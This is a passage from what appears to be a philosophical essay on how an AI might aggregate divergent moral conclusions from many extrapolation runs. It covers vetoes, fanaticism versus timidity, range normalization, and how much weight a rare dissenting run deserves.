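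Baker doubts that we can leave out extreme theories on the grounds that we know they are false. Any moral theory, Baker argues, has an amplified version that gives the same verdict on every choice but on which everything matters a thousand or a billion times as much. Because the verdicts are the same, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the amplified version is false. This argument has less force for extrapolation runs if their numbers come only from preferences between lotteries, because multiplying all of an endpoint's scores by the same positive number then describes the same endpoint.

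Vetoes protect against extreme hopes but not extreme fears. If each endpoint could veto its worst future, E1 would remove C, E2 and E4 would remove A, and E3 would remove D, leaving only B. But if E4 had ranked B last, no future would remain. Giving every endpoint a veto, however little support it has, has the same effect as treating the vetoed option as infinitely bad, so it would also forbid Doug's lie.

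The designer could require a minimum weight for a veto, and should then count all the runs that reject an option together, not separately by endpoint. In the example, 40 runs rank C last, 36 rank A last, 24 rank D last and none ranks B last. A 20% minimum leaves only B, but a 25% minimum also allows D, so a veto with a minimum weight has to be combined with some other protection against E4's million.

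### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

There is an underlying reason why a satisfactory remedy is hard to find. Newberry and Ord cite a result that Nick Beckstead first set out for uncertainty about facts and later developed with Teruji Thomas. It starts with a benefit that is certain. Reducing the probability by 1% while making the benefit ten times as large looks like an improvement, and so does each repetition of this step. After 459 steps the probability is below 1%, and after 1,375 it is below one in a million, while the benefit is unimaginably large.

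There are three ways to respond:

- Recklessness: accept every step and conclude that the one-in-a-million chance is better than the certain benefit.
- Timidity: hold that at some step no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a 1% reduction in its probability.
- Intransitivity: accept every step but deny that the last gamble is better than the first.

Adding up scores at face value is reckless, while capping them is timid. Majority voting on pairs of options can be intransitive, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their moral parliament can be too. They describe intransitivity as almost necessary to avoid fanaticism, and suggest that timid approaches to moral uncertainty deserve more study.

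*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that fanaticism is the least bad choice. Someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the ones above. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their ranking may even depend on events that the decision can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has a ceiling and history has already brought the world close to it, another billion happy lives add almost nothing, so their value depends on how well ancient lives went.

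These arguments are strong when all the benefits are on one scale. They apply to endpoints only if there is a fact about how the endpoints' scales compare. E4 is fanatical in Wilkinson's sense, since it would give up C for a minute chance of D. An AI could accept Wilkinson's arguments about gambles and still deny that E4's million is a larger quantity than E1's 10. It would then have no reason to follow E4, and ignoring E4's numbers would not be timid. This reply is harder to make for endpoints that share a value, such as E2 and E3.

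### A rare run that has noticed a grave wrong

A rule that ignores stakes can fail as badly as a fanatical one. Suppose the AI must choose between two designs for the digital minds in C. Ninety-nine runs prefer the cheaper design, but only by a thousandth of the gap between their best and worst possible futures. The remaining run concludes that the cheaper design would wrong those minds so gravely that the resulting future would rank among the worst possible, while the other design would lead to one of the best.

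Ranking rules select the cheaper design by 99 to 1. The median, a 2% threshold and any normalization that uses only these two options also select it. But if the AI uses range normalization over all possible futures, the 99 runs contribute 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 in favour of the cheaper design, and the one run contributes about 0.01 against it. The AI therefore chooses the other design, and each of the 99 runs loses only 0.001 on its normalized scale.

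This seems right, and it resembles a judgment that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find plausible. Someone almost certain of consequentialism may still refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because they still suspect that killing is gravely wrong. A small delegation in Bostrom's moral parliament could get the same result by trading votes.

But the arithmetic that helps the one run here also meant that Sophie had to tell the truth to a murderer. An endpoint with 1% of the weight can prevail under range normalization whenever the others' preference is smaller than about 1% of their range. If the range includes the best and worst possible universes, their preferences in nearly every ordinary decision are that small.

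### How much one run in a hundred should count

If endpoints are evidence, the first question is whether the run that reached E4 made a mistake. One occurrence in 100 independent runs is consistent with a long-run share anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, and if the true share were 1%, more than a third of such sets would contain no run that reached E4. More runs would narrow this range but wouldn't show whether E4 is right. The AI could also present E4's main argument to new runs and record how many accept it. A good argument about an overlooked wrong should persuade some of them.

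An AI that treats endpoints as evidence can't dismiss E4 just because few endpoints support it. A small chance of a very great wrong is a reason for caution, if the stakes can be meaningfully compared. It is a better reason to avoid an option when a nearly equal alternative exists than to commit all resources to D, because avoiding the option sacrifices little of what matters under the other endpoints, while committing everything to D sacrifices nearly all of it.

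If endpoints are parties, the size of E4's numbers matters much less, because caring about something without limit doesn't give a person the right to decide for everyone. Szabo and colleagues take this view of their robot, whose weights represent how widely a society supports each theory. They object to fanaticism partly because people would not accept a machine that ignored the views most of them hold. On this view, 1% of the resources is a natural share for E4. A 1% chance of controlling everything is harder to justify, since the other 99 people also have a claim to be protected from the result.

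The run that objected to the cheaper design is a harder case for this reading, because the wrong it identified would be done to digital minds that don't yet exist and have no runs of their own. Giving the objection 1% of the influence may be fair to the person who raised it, but it doesn't settle what the AI owes those minds.
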